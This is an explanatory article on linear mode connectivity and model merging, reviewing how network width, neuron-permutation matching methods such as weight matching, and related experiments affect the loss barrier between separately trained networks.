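# Network width and linear mode connectivity: do wider networks merge more easily?

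## What it means for two trained networks to be linearly connected

Some pairs of trained neural networks have linear mode connectivity (LMC), but most do not. A network's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so a straight line joins any two networks of the same shape, and every point on that line is also a network. The pair is linearly connected if all the networks on the line do the task about as well as the two at the ends. ("Mode" here is an older word for a low point of the loss.) The midpoint of the line is the average of the two networks, so linearly connected networks can be merged into one just by averaging their weights.

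Two networks trained separately on the same task usually fail this test badly. Experiments since 2021 have found that the failure shrinks as the networks get wider and can vanish at large widths. In some experiments, researchers averaged the networks exactly as training left them, while in others they first reordered the neurons of one network to match the other. The results from these two methods are separate findings, though they are easy to confuse.

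### Weights, width and random seeds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

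The width of a hidden layer is the number of neurons in it or, in a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the number of channels. Experimenters usually widen every layer of a standard architecture by the same factor, called the width multiplier. For example, ResNet-20 is a common 20-layer image classifier, and a 16× ResNet-20 has 16 times as many channels in every layer. The number of weights between two widened layers grows with the square of the multiplier, so 16× means roughly 256 times as many weights.

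Training starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with different seeds end with very different weights but nearly the same accuracy.

### The loss barrier

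Write A and B for the two lists of trained weights and L for the loss. The network a fraction λ of the way from A to B has weights (1 − λ)A + λB. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, defined the loss barrier as

barrier(A, B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − λ)A + λB) − [(1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B)] }

To test whether two trained networks are linearly connected, we measure the loss at points along the straight line between their weights and subtract the linear interpolation of the two end losses. The networks are linearly connected when the largest difference is about zero. How far from zero it can be is a matter of judgement.

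In an older formula, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), who introduced the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtracted the mean of the two end losses from the peak loss, wherever on the line the peak fell. Suppose A has a loss of 0.2, B has a loss of 0.6, and the loss climbs steadily from one to the other. The mean is 0.4, so the older formula gives a barrier of 0.2, while the formula of Entezari and colleagues gives zero. Entezari and colleagues changed the formula for this reason. The two formulas agree when the end losses are equal, as they nearly are for two seeds of one training recipe, so the choice matters mainly for networks trained on different data. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, use a third formula that subtracts the larger of the two end losses and so never gives a higher barrier than the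 other two.

The peak is normally near the middle of the path. Entezari and colleagues found that measuring the barrier at λ = 1/2 instead of over the whole path changed it by less than 0.0001, so they reported only the midpoint value, as many later experiments do. The full formula can never give a negative barrier, because the excess is exactly zero at both ends, but the midpoint value is negative when the merged model outperforms both original networks.

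The barrier also depends on whether one measures loss or accuracy. A classifier gives each class a score, and the standard loss (cross-entropy) depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. In a two-class case where the right class scores 4 and the wrong one 2, the network gives the right answer a probability of 88 per cent, for a loss of 0.13. If both scores shrink fourfold, to 1 and 0.5, the predicted label stays the same, but the probability drops to 62 per cent and the loss rises to 0.47. Averaging weights can shrink scores this way. Multiplying all scores by one well-chosen constant, known as temperature calibration, corrects this without changing any predicted label. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) therefore treats LMC and LMC under temperature calibration as separate properties. In the calibrated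 version, every network on the line gets its own constant before the barrier is computed. This requirement is weaker, so a result obtained under it does not establish LMC without calibration.

### Curved paths and straight ones

A low-loss path almost always exists between two trained networks if the path can bend. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) searched for such paths in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. They held the two trained networks fixed and connected them with two straight segments that met at a movable corner. To train the corner, they repeatedly picked a random point on the path, computed the loss there, and shifted the corner to lower it. For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the loss along the finished path was nearly constant.

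Test error rose sharply along the straight line between the same kinds of networks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the error of VGG-16 (an older convolutional design) reached 90 per cent at the midpoint, the same as random guessing. Two other designs peaked at 80 and 66 per cent. Garipov and colleagues also reported a result relevant to width: as they gave the networks more parameters, the curved path became shorter relative to the straight line, though it was still longer in their experiments.

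So there are three claims to keep apart:

- A and B are joined by some curve of low loss.
- A and B are joined by a straight line of low loss, with their weights as training left them.
- A is joined by a straight line of low loss to a reordered copy of B.

Connection by a straight line between the networks as trained is the strongest claim. It implies connection by a curve, because a straight line is a kind of curve, and connection by a straight line after reordering, because leaving the neurons in their original order counts as a reordering. The reverse implications don't hold. In particular, a straight line from A to the reordered copy of B doesn't reach B itself, because the copy is at a different point in weight space even though it computes the same function.

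### Why reordering neurons matters

A small network shows how reordering neurons can ruin a weight average. It passes one number x through two hidden ReLU neurons without biases and adds their outputs. The first neuron has incoming weight 1 and is active for positive x, and the second has incoming weight −1 and is active for negative x, so the output is the absolute value |x|.

Swapping the two neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 and leaves the outgoing weights at 1 and 1, so the network still computes |x|. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes both incoming weights zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

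At a fraction λ of the way from A to B, the incoming weights are 1 − 2λ and −(1 − 2λ), and the output is |1 − 2λ| times |x|. The squared error on the inputs 1 and −1 is 0 at both ends, 0.25 a quarter of the way along, and 1 at the midpoint. The barrier is therefore 1, even though A and B compute the same function.

Add one spare neuron and a bent path with no loss at all appears. Give the spare an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0, so that it starts out idle. Then:

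1. Fade out the first neuron's outgoing weight while fading in the spare's. The spare does the same job, so the output holds steady.
2. The first neuron is now idle. Turn its incoming weight from 1 to −1.
3. Fade it in while fading out the second neuron, whose job it now does.
4. Turn the idle second neuron's incoming weight from −1 to 1.
5. Fade it in while fading out the spare.

The two neurons have now swapped places without changing the output. This is impossible with only two neurons, because one incoming weight has to pass through zero along the way, and the other neuron cannot then cover both positive and negative inputs. Şimşek and colleagues proved a general version in 2021, which Entezari and colleagues cite. If a network of the smallest sufficient widths reaches zero loss only at isolated, reordered copies of one solution, adding one neuron per layer joins all the copies into one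 connected set. A little extra width is therefore enough to create curved connections, but in this example the straight line still has a barrier of 1.

The general rule uses permutation matrices. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by it shuffles the rows of whatever stands to its right. For the swap above, P has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Let W be the incoming weight matrix of a hidden layer, b its biases, and V the weight matrix of the next layer. Replace

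W by PW, b by Pb, and V by VPᵀ,

where Pᵀ is the transpose of P and undoes the shuffle. The layer now produces the same outputs in a new order, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and does not care where the neuron stands. The next layer reads them in that order, since PᵀP is the identity matrix, and the network's function is unchanged. To reorder all hidden layers at once, give each layer k its own Pₖ and replace Wₖ by PₖWₖPₖ₋₁ᵀ, leaving the input and the final output in place. This is permutation symmetry.

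ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, in which doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. Entezari and colleagues set this symmetry aside, reasoning that SGD tends to find solutions with balanced scales, whereas it is equally likely to reach any ordering of the neurons.

A layer of n neurons has n! (n factorial) orderings, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, and 512 have more than 10¹¹⁶⁶. The counts for separate layers multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a perceptron with three layers of 512 neurons and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, compared with perhaps 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Each trained network therefore has that many copies in weight space that compute the same function, and the seed alone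 determines which one a training run reaches.

### Choosing a permutation

Unlike A and B in the toy case, two networks trained from different seeds are not exact reorderings of each other, so we look for the reordering that brings B nearest to A. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three methods for this, all of which involve solving the linear assignment problem. Given a square table of scores with a row for each neuron of A and a column for each neuron of B, the problem is to pair every row with a different column so that the total score is as high as possible. Standard algorithms solve this exactly in polynomial time, without trying all n! pairings.

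Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike. It runs the same examples through both networks, records every neuron's output, and scores each pair of neurons by summing the product of their outputs over the examples. Maximising the total score is the same as minimising the squared distance between A's recorded outputs and B's reordered ones. In the toy network, with inputs 1 and −1, A's neurons output (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B's output (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each crossed pair scores 1 and each straight pair scores 0, so the routine finds the swap. One pass over the training data, often less, is enough to collect the outputs, and each layer is matched separately.

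Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the permutation that minimises the distance between A's weights and B's reordered weights. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so this is the same as maximising the sum of products of corresponding weights. The difficulty is that each layer's weight matrix has its rows shuffled by one permutation and its columns by the previous layer's, so the layers cannot be solved one by one. Ainsworth and colleagues proved the joint problem NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, with no efficient algorithm guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best answer. They settle for a step-by-step approximation:

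1. Start with every layer of B in its existing order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. At each one, hold the other permutations fixed and score every pair of neurons by how well their incoming weights agree plus how well their outgoing weights agree.
3. Solve the assignment problem for that layer and adopt the answer.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

In the toy network each crossed pair scores 1 + 1 = 2 and each straight pair scores −1 + 1 = 0, which again gives the swap. The procedure always terminates, generally within seconds to a few minutes, though it may stop at an ordering that is hard to improve one layer at a time but is not the best overall. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) points out that the permutation taking B to A need not be the reverse of the one taking A to B. With three networks, mapping A through the other two and back can leave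 its units in a different order. Crisostomi removes this inconsistency by giving each network one permutation into a common ordering, instead of using a permutation for each pair.

The third method, the straight-through estimator, goes after the loss of the merged model itself. The obstacle is that a permutation is all or nothing. It has no slightly altered version, so there is no gradient to follow. The method gets round this by keeping a second, unrestricted set of weights:

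1. Set the unrestricted weights equal to A's.
2. Find the reordering of B closest to them, using the weight-matching procedure. On the first round this is simply the weight-matching answer.
3. Average A with the reordered B and compute the loss of that average on a batch of training data.
4. Work out how the reordered weights ought to move to lower the loss, and apply that move to the unrestricted weights as if step 2 had not intervened.
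5. Go back to step 2 with the next batch.

This method runs a full training loop and solves a matching problem at every step, so it needs far more compute than the other two. It gave the lowest barriers, but only by a small margin. Most later work on width uses weight matching because it is fast and needs no data.

If a matching method finds a permutation that removes the barrier, one exists, but if it fails, a better permutation may still exist. Ainsworth and colleagues concede that for realistic widths the search space is too large for anyone to refute the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues that a good permutation generally exists. Matching also changes the shape of the loss and accuracy curves near their ends, which the barrier does not measure. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) matched 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks at 16× width on CIFAR-10 and moved a tenth of the way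 from one network towards the other. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.07 points for pairs left in their original order.

### Networks that share a starting point

The width experiments concern networks that start from separate random weights. Most merging in practice is easier, because the networks start from the same pretrained weights and are then fine-tuned separately. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) found that averaging the weights of several such networks often gives a better model than picking the best one, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single network.

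Frankle and colleagues measured how much training two networks must share to end up linearly connected. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different example orders and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the barrier between the two trained copies, and repeated the experiment with the copy made at different points in training. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 needed about the first 3 per cent of training to be shared. ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger image set, needed about 20 per cent.

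Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) also found, in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, that sharing only the random starting weights was not enough to make two networks linearly connected. They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on chest X-rays, or on photographs and drawings, with networks trained on those images from scratch. Pairs of fine-tuned networks had no barrier between them, while pairs trained from scratch had a clear one, even when both started from identical random weights.

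The usual explanation is that pretraining determines what each neuron does and fine-tuning changes the network too little to rearrange those roles, so the neurons in the fine-tuned copies already match. Song and Zheng add that if the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most M, the loss of the averaged network exceeds the mean of the two original networks' losses by at most (M/8) times the squared distance between them. Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 193 between two networks fine-tuned on photographs and 815 between two trained from scratch, which makes the bound about 18 times tighter for the fine-tuned pair if M is the same. But on X-rays the distances were much closer, at 200 and 255, and the barrier still appeared only for the pair trained from scratch. Distance alone therefore cannot explain the difference, and the agreement between neurons probably explains much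 of it. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) write in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that merging independently trained networks without that agreement "remains challenging".

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not always linearly connected. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned to classify text, for instance to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random initialization of the small output layer. The copies fell into clusters, with low loss on the lines between copies in the same cluster and barriers between clusters. On the sentence task, copies in one cluster relied on shared words, so they would accept that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat", while copies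 in the other took grammar into account. On a second task, spotting duplicate questions, longer training moved some copies near the edge of the word-matching cluster towards the other cluster, but those in the middle became more firmly fixed where they were.

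## Width experiments on networks averaged as trained

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues trained networks of many widths from separate random seeds, averaged them in pairs without reordering any neurons, and measured the barrier. In shallow networks the barrier first rose with width and then fell towards zero. In deep convolutional networks it stayed high at every width they tried.

### The sweep

The sweep covered four kinds of network:

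- a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 neurons
- a shallow convolutional network, with two convolutional layers of 8 to 1,024 channels
- VGG-16, with 16 to 128 channels
- ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-20, with 16 to 256 channels

Each kind of network was trained on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MNIST is the easiest and CIFAR-100 the hardest. Each plotted point is the mean midpoint barrier of five pairs of networks, though the paper's appendix gives the number as ten.

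Training used SGD without weight decay (a common penalty that keeps weights small) or random alterations of the images. It stopped when the training loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data (3,000 for perceptrons), so the wider networks fitted their training images almost perfectly.

The barriers are measured in training error, the share of training images that a network misclassifies. A barrier of 0.32 means that the merged model's training error is 32 percentage points higher than the original networks'. The table lists the barrier, then the original networks' test error after the slash. The perceptron and the shallow network both have a width of 1,024.

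| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.15 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.80 / 0.72 |
| Shallow convolutional | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.49 / 0.63 |
| VGG-16 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.06 | 0.90 / 0.17 | 0.99 / 0.47 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.90 / 0.17 | 0.99 / 0.43 |

At this width, averaging two perceptrons barely hurts their performance on MNIST but severely hurts it on CIFAR-100. As the shallow networks got even wider, their barriers became small on the harder datasets too, but the barriers began to fall at smaller widths on MNIST and SVHN.

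Random guessing gives an error of 0.90 with ten equally common classes and 0.99 with 100, so the merged VGG-16 and ResNet-18 models were guessing or close to it. Widening the networks did not change this. Entezari and colleagues attributed the result to depth, since adding layers to the shallow networks also raised their barriers sharply. But error barriers do not reflect improvements that leave the merged model guessing, so the flat curves show only that no width in the range made the merged models useful, not that width had no effect on them.

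The way these networks were trained and merged may also have kept the barriers high. The VGG-16 networks here contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using a stored mean and variance. Averaging two networks also averages these stored values, which then don't fit the merged model and need to be recomputed by running some data through it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, did this for ResNet-20 and found that the barrier between networks averaged as trained fell substantially as width increased up to 32×. They add that an earlier study with the same set-up missed the improvement because it skipped this step. Entezari and colleagues don't mention this step. The lack of weight decay may also matter, because Ito and colleagues later found that weakening weight decay stops even wide networks from merging.

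### Why the barrier rises before it falls

The rise and fall reminded Entezari and colleagues of double descent, a pattern in the test error of single networks. Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its test error falls, then rises once the model starts to fit the noise in its training data. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that in many neural networks the test error falls a second time if the model keeps growing. The error peaks between the two descents at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues explain informally that at this size there is effectively only one way to fit the data, so fitting a few wrong labels distorts everything else the model has learned. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and SGD finds one that absorbs the wrong labels with little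 damage.

Whether double descent appears depends on how a network is trained. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers do not expect it when training stops early, and it generally does not appear as language models are scaled up. Entezari and colleagues trained their networks to near-zero loss, where double descent is most likely to appear.

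The barrier peaked at about the width where the networks could just fit the training data, which is also where test error peaks in double descent. Perceptrons reached the peak at a smaller width than convolutional networks. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, have since proved that the barrier follows a double descent in two-layer networks, though for networks matched before averaging.

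Part of the rise comes from how the barrier is defined. It is the averaged network's error minus the original networks' error, so networks with high error can't have a large barrier. Suppose two networks get 70 per cent of the training images wrong in a ten-class task. If their average guesses at random, it gets 90 per cent wrong, and the barrier is only 0.20. If the two networks had fitted the images perfectly and their average still guessed at random, the barrier would be 0.90. Widening a very narrow network lowers its own error and so raises the largest possible barrier, until the training error reaches zero. This alone would tend to put a peak near the interpolation threshold.

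*On Linear Mode Connectivity up to Permutation of Hidden Neurons*, a master's thesis by Kalaivanan (2023), reports on 50 networks at each width from 2 to 512. In an extreme case, the networks with two neurons per hidden layer got 11 per cent of the MNIST test digits right, no better than guessing. The averaged networks also performed at chance, so the barrier was near zero and the original networks looked linearly connected.

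An experiment with wrong labels also suggests that the barrier peak and the double descent peak in test error have different causes. Wrong labels make the double descent peak much more prominent. But when Entezari and colleagues gave random labels to up to 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, the barrier curve for perceptrons kept its shape and rose only slightly.

The ceiling can't explain why the barrier falls at large widths, though. The original networks already fit the training data at those widths, so a falling barrier means that the merged model is improving. Kalaivanan attributes this to duplicate neurons. On Moons, a toy task of separating two interlocking half-circles of points in a plane, each hidden neuron defines a line through the plane, and in networks with 512 neurons many of the lines nearly coincided. If a large share of the neurons in both networks compute nearly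 the same few functions, neurons in the same position will often match by chance, and averaging them does little harm.

To test this, Kalaivanan combined neurons whose incoming weights and biases pointed in almost the same direction. This cut the 512 neurons to about 272 and raised the individual networks' test loss from 0.004 to 0.027. The reduced networks performed much worse when averaged, and their barriers no longer fell with width. This is good evidence for Moons, where a neuron has only two incoming weights and a bias, so near-duplicates are common. The result may not hold for CIFAR, where a neuron that takes the whole image as input has 3,072 incoming weights.

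### The conjecture

Entezari and colleagues proposed that the barriers exist only because each training run ends with the neurons in a different order. Informally, they conjectured that we can reorder the neurons of most SGD solutions so that no barrier remains between any two of them. Formally, they conjectured that there is some width h such that every network at least that wide has a set of solutions with this property, and SGD finds a solution in that set with high probability. They proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights.

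The width condition makes the conjecture hard to refute. It gives no value for h, so if a barrier remains after reordering at one width, a wider network might still have none. The conjecture also does not cover narrow networks, so a barrier there that no reordering removes would not refute it.

The restriction to SGD solutions matters too, because Ainsworth and colleagues constructed good solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect, though SGD does not normally reach them. So if the conjecture is true, it depends partly on training and not only on the network's architecture.

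The conjecture also says that each network has a single reordering that works with all the others at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that existing experiments establish only that, for each pair of networks, some reordering connects the two.

### Shuffled copies as a stand-in

The direct way to test the conjecture is to try every ordering. Entezari and colleagues put the limit of this at 16 neurons in a single hidden layer, which already have about 20 trillion orderings. They used an indirect test instead:

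1. Train one network and make copies of it with the neurons randomly shuffled. The copies satisfy the conjecture by construction, because undoing the shuffle removes the barrier.
2. Train other networks separately, from different seeds.
3. Compare the barriers among the shuffled copies with the barriers among the separately trained networks. If separate runs differ only in the order of their neurons, the two should match.

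The two barriers matched closely in a comparison that drew on more than 3,000 trained networks. In perceptrons and shallow convolutional networks, they rose and fell with width in almost the same way. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, both stayed high.

They then repeated the comparison after using simulated annealing to search for good neuron orderings. The method starts from some ordering, swaps a few random neurons, and measures the merged model's training error. It keeps a swap that lowers the error, and sometimes keeps one that raises it so that the search does not get stuck early. The chance of keeping a bad swap shrinks as the search goes on. A run of 50,000 steps took nearly three hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

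The search hardly lowered the barrier when it aligned five networks at once. It did better with two, especially on MNIST and SVHN, and it nearly removed the barrier for one-hidden-layer perceptrons on MNIST at every width. Longer searches lowered the barrier further. For 16-neuron perceptrons on MNIST, the barrier was 0.47 after 10 steps, 0.19 after 1,000 and 0.055 after 50,000. The search gave similar results on shuffled copies and on separately trained networks, which Entezari and colleagues took as further support for the conjecture.

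The successes are the strongest part of this evidence. We can learn very little from the failures, because the search could not find a perfect ordering for shuffled copies of VGG-16 or ResNet-18, even though one exists for every shuffled copy.

The match between the barriers is weaker evidence than it looks. In the deep networks it is nearly automatic, since any two merged models that perform at chance have about the same barrier. Even in shallow networks, we would expect similar barriers whether or not the conjecture is true. Averaging a network with either a shuffled copy of itself or a separately trained network pairs each neuron with an unrelated one, even if the separately trained network has learned quite different neurons.

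The experiments of Brown and colleagues support this worry. They paired the neurons of two ResNet-20 networks as well as possible and measured how closely the paired neurons' outputs agreed. The agreement stayed nearly constant as the networks got wider, while the barrier fell both with and without reordering. Averaging a trained network with a random, untrained one whose weights had the same overall size also reduced accuracy less as width grew. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise well, and the weights of another network act partly as noise. A low barrier therefore doesn't show that two networks have learned the same neurons.

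Efficient matching methods made direct tests possible in 2022. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) found neuron orderings that removed the barrier in wide fully connected networks, as the conjecture predicts. In simple convolutional networks, a notable barrier remained in most settings, including wide networks, and it grew with a larger learning rate (the size of each training step).

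### Width or accuracy

Wider networks usually have lower test error, so the barrier may shrink because of the lower error rather than the width. Entezari and colleagues plotted the barrier against test error for every combination of architecture and dataset, and the two rose together among the shallow networks. For the perceptron with width 1,024, going from MNIST to CIFAR-100 raises the test error from 0.02 to 0.72 and the barrier from 0.02 to 0.80. The difficulty of the task can therefore move the barrier across nearly its whole range with no change in width.

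The deep networks do not follow this pattern, as they have low test error but high barriers. ResNet-18 has about half the perceptron's test error on MNIST and a barrier of 0.89, so low error is not enough to make networks merge. Kalaivanan's results also suggest that width has some effect separate from that of test error. Test accuracy on MNIST levelled off at 98.5 per cent from 128 neurons per layer upwards, while the barrier tended to fall as width increased up to 512.

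Neither result is conclusive. Separating the two effects would require comparing networks of different widths with the same test error, which Entezari and colleagues did not do. They also measured the high barriers for deep networks over a narrow range of widths. Ito and colleagues have since averaged VGG-11 networks at 16× width and ResNet-20 networks at 32× width without reordering, and lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

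## Width experiments after the neurons have been matched

Two deep networks whose direct average fails completely can still be merged if their neurons are matched first and the networks are wide enough. Ainsworth and colleagues showed this in 2022 with the first pair of separately trained ResNets to have zero loss barrier between them. At ordinary width, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it.

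### VGG-16 and ResNet-20 at rising widths

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at a series of width multipliers. They reordered the neurons of one network in each pair by weight matching, then measured the loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. Neither architecture showed linear mode connectivity at 1×. The loss barrier shrank as the networks got wider, and it was close to zero at about 4× for VGG-16 and at 32× for ResNet-20.

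The two architectures may differ less than these multipliers suggest, because they start from different widths. A standard VGG-16 has 64 channels in its first layers and 512 in its last, while a standard ResNet-20 has 16 and 64. VGG-16 at 4× and ResNet-20 at 32× therefore both have 2,048 channels in their last layers.

Entezari and colleagues had found that the merged VGG-16 performed at chance at every width they tried, but their study differed from Ainsworth and colleagues' in more than the matching. Unlike Entezari and colleagues, Ainsworth and colleagues trained with weight decay and random alterations of the images. They also replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, as Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) point out in *REPAIR*. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance afresh for each example from all the neurons in a layer, so the merged model has no stored values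 to become out of date. We therefore can't attribute the difference in results to matching alone.

A 32× network has about 1,000 times as many weights as the standard one. For ResNet-20, the number of weights rises from about 270,000 to about 274 million, to classify a dataset with 50,000 training images. Training computation rises by a similar factor, and an 8× VGG-16 used up all the memory of the GPUs available to Ainsworth and colleagues. Matching takes little computation by comparison, and took 194 seconds for a 32× ResNet-20.

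The extra weights add little accuracy. In the experiments of Kiss and colleagues, individual ResNet-20 networks classified 93.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at 4× width and 94.5 per cent at 16×, a gain of one percentage point for 16 times as many weights. Few people would train networks this wide except to study merging. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024), which proposes another merging method, tested widths only up to 8× because wider networks are less likely to be used in practice. Its merged models did not reach a zero barrier at any width tested.

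The width a pair of networks needs also depends on the task. Perceptrons with three hidden layers of 512 neurons reached a zero barrier on MNIST without widening, while ResNet-50 at standard width on ImageNet still had a third of its original barrier after matching. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that a network must be wide enough to capture the complexity of its data, and that a wider ResNet-50 would do better. But matching can fail even on easy data, as their list of known failures includes VGG networks on MNIST.

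### Why matching fails in thin networks

Ainsworth and colleagues offer two explanations for the barriers that remain in thin networks. Either a good permutation exists and the search fails to find it, or thin networks differ in some way that reordering neurons cannot undo.

The weight-matching procedure recovered the exact shuffle within three or four passes over the layers when given a network and a randomly shuffled copy of it. But no permutation exactly matches separately trained networks, and the one with the smallest distance between weights may not give the lowest loss.

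There is direct evidence that weight matching can miss a good permutation. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues pruned two trained networks by repeatedly deleting the smallest 20 per cent of their weights and retraining. Weight matching applied to the pruned networks left a higher barrier than the permutation computed from the same networks before pruning. It also failed to connect partly trained networks, even though the permutation found at the end of training connected them. These networks had few weights or little training rather than few neurons, but they show that a barrier can remain because the search missed a better permutation.

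The other explanation also has support. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that the layers of two trained networks are related by linear maps, in which a neuron of one network corresponds to a mixture of neurons in the other. They argue that in infinitely wide networks some of these maps are also permutations, which would explain why reordering is enough only at large widths. If so, a method that allows mixtures should do better on thin networks. *Harmony in Diversity* does this with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the mixtures of two sets of variables that agree most closely. The method beat permutation matching at the widths tested but did not reach a zero barrier. Jordan and colleagues cite an earlier method by Singh and Jaggi that also allows mixtures. When it connected two ResNet-18 networks, accuracy fell to 77 per cent along the path, from more than 93 per cent at the ends.

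A third possibility is that thin networks are connected in a weaker pattern. Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* that, after matching, a straight low-loss line connects one central solution, the star model, to every other solution, even when the others have barriers between them. They expect this to happen at a fraction of the width that ordinary pairs need to connect.

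A star model is a network trained to have low loss at random points on the lines between it and 50 other networks. The neurons of those 50 networks are matched to the star model's again after every pass through the data. The barrier is then measured between the star model and five networks not used in this training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier in training loss was 0.38 between two ordinary matched networks and 0.08 between the star model and a new network. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding barriers were 2.9 and 0.76.

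The low barriers between the star model and new networks are good evidence for the star shape, because training could not have tailored the star model to those networks. But the barriers are not zero, and on ImageNet the barrier fell only from 5.9 to 2.8. The ImageNet star model also had about twice the training loss of an ordinary network, so it was hardly a solution to the task. These experiments compared standard architectures and did not test the prediction about width.

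### A pair that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues built a small example in which reordering certainly isn't enough. The task is to classify points (x₁, x₂) in a square running from −1 to 1 in both directions. A point is positive if x₁ is below 0 and x₂ is above 0, which covers a quarter of the square. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons and predicts "positive" when its output is at least 0. Networks A and B both compute

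f(x₁, x₂) = −max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₂),

which is zero on the positive quarter and negative everywhere else. They differ only in which layer does what:

- Network A checks x₂ in the first hidden layer. It passes x₁ along as 1 − x₁, which is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the second layer can check it.
- Network B checks x₁ in the first hidden layer and passes x₂ along for the second layer to check.

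Two layers of two neurons have four possible orderings, so we can work out every midpoint by hand. For two of the orderings, the first layer's weights cancel and the merged network outputs −1 for every input, so it classifies every point as negative. For the other two, it outputs −max(0, x₁ − x₂) and classifies a point as positive when x₁ ≤ x₂, which is half the square. All four merged networks misclassify a quarter of the square.

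Reordering fails here because it only moves neurons within a layer, and the two networks perform the same computations in different layers. Ainsworth and colleagues argue that similar counterexamples can be built in larger networks, for instance in ResNets where different layers are set to do nothing. If SGD often produced such pairs, extra width would not obviously help. They infer that SGD is biased towards solutions that can be connected, but they don't know how the bias arises.

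### From pairs to larger sets

Zero barriers between pairs don't mean that three or more networks can be merged together. Sharma and colleagues separate three properties that earlier work had run together:

- Weak connectivity: for every pair of networks in a set, some reordering connects them. The reordering of B that suits A may differ from the one that suits C.
- Simultaneous weak connectivity: one reordering connects two sequences of networks at every step, such as A and B at each stage of their training.
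- Strong connectivity: each network has a single reordering, and all the reordered networks are connected to one another.

The width results for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are evidence for weak connectivity only. Merging three or more networks needs the strong form.

The formal conjecture of Entezari and colleagues requires even more than strong connectivity. One reordered copy of A must connect to every network in the set without reordering any of them. Because A is also in the set, the copy would have a straight low-loss line to A and another to any other network B, so two straight segments would join every pair of networks as they are. Sharma and colleagues know of no direct evidence for this. The two-neuron network that computes |x| and its swapped copy are strongly connected, because swapping one of them back makes them identical. But they do not meet the conjecture's requirement, because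 neither ordering has a barrier-free line to both.

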